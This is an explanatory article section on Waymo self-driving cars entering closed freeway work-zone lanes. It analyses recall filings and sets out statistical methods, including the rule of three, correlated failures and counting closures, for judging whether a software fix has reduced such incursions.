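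Both statements can be true. An incursion causes harm only if a person or object is in the way and the car fails to stop. Waymo's cars still had working sensors in the closed lanes, and nothing in the filings suggests that they had trouble detecting people or trucks. That is a reason to think the risk was lower than it looks in the videos. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes also supports this view, though the detailed comparison used data from surface streets.

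Eleven incursions without a collision are weak evidence of safety, however. If each one had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of none in 11 would be

0.76¹¹ = 0.049

or about 5%. The record is therefore just compatible with a collision in nearly one incursion out of four. Since some of these events probably happened at the same site under the same conditions, the evidence is weaker still. The true risk may be much lower than 24%, but the absence of collisions can't establish that.

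A ban will also move some passengers into cars with human drivers, who crash on freeways and drive into work zones too. If Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall, the ban could lead to more injuries in total, even while protecting the crews. The public data can't settle this, because they include neither the cars' freeway mileage nor the number of closures they passed. The evidence supported the department on the narrower matter it had to decide, because the same failure had returned after a fix and any car in the fleet could repeat it at the next closure.

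### How much driving would show that a fix works

The simplest evidence for a fix is a long distance without an incursion. Suppose the fleet used to have one incursion in every M freeway miles. If incursions occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

P = e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without an incursion, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To show that the rate has at least halved, 3/n must equal 1/(2M), which requires n = 6M miles without an incursion.

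If the old rate was one incursion per million freeway miles, for example, the fleet needs to drive 6 million miles without one. If an incursion does happen, the fleet needs to drive farther.

| Incursions during the trial | Miles needed to show that the rate has halved | Miles needed to show that it has fallen by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6M | 30M |
| 1 | 9.5M | 47M |
| 2 | 12.6M | 63M |

In practice, a company needs a fix far better than the improvement it is trying to prove, because one that only just halves the rate will seldom pass the first test. It would produce three incursions on average in 6M miles, and the chance of none is 5%. The chance of none rises to 55% for a fix that cuts the rate by 90%, and to 94% for one that cuts it by 99%.

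Waymo's freeway mileage isn't public, but the dates allow a rough estimate in months. The June filing lists incursions on three days in about six months, or one day every two months. If the fleet drove the same freeway distance every month, M would be two months of driving and 6M would be a year. The cars resumed freeway driving on June 25, and the November recall lists no event before October 1. At that rate, the fleet would have had about a 20% chance of going those 14 weeks without an incursion even if the update had changed nothing. The lack of listed incursions in that period was therefore weak evidence that the June remedy had worked, and weaker still if the gradual return meant fewer miles.

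This calculation counts days with an incursion rather than cars because cars at the same closure run the same software and meet the same cones, signs and lighting, so their errors are not independent. Suppose each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a closure. If the errors were independent, three cars in a row would all misread the same closure only once in a billion times. But if the software reliably misreads one layout in 1,000, every car that reaches such a layout enters the closure, and we would expect incursions to come in groups. The filings show this pattern, with five cars on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. The June filing doesn't establish that all the cars on a given day entered the same closure, though the grouping by date and area suggests a shared cause.

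Treating such cars as independent makes the old rate seem much more certain than it is. With 95% confidence, the true average would be between about half and 1.7 times the observed figure if there were thirteen independent events, but between a fifth and nearly three times if there were only three. M is equally uncertain, so 6M miles may be too few.

Similarly, if 50 cars pass one closure without trouble, that is much closer to one test of the software than to 50, although the traffic around each car differs. Six million miles past many differently arranged closures would therefore be much better evidence than the same distance on a few freeways with little roadwork.

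The overlap can also hide whether the driving software has improved. If staff notice the first incursion at a site and immediately route the rest of the fleet away, an event like the one on May 18 might involve one car instead of seven. The crew would be safer, but the software would be no better at handling the next unfamiliar closure. A regulator would need one count of the closures that at least one car entered and another of the cars that followed the first one in.

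Counting closures instead of miles could also make the proof much faster, because most freeway miles are ordinary road and don't test how the car handles a closure. If cars used to enter the closed lane at one closure in 500, the rule of three requires 3,000 varied closures without an incursion to show that the rate has halved. Waymo can collect these with specialists at the wheel, but when a specialist takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Engineers can rerun the moment in simulation, though the result depends partly on how realistically the simulated traffic reacts. On a closed track, a crew can set out cones in a new pattern for each run with no workers behind them, so nobody has to take over when the car heads into the closed lane.
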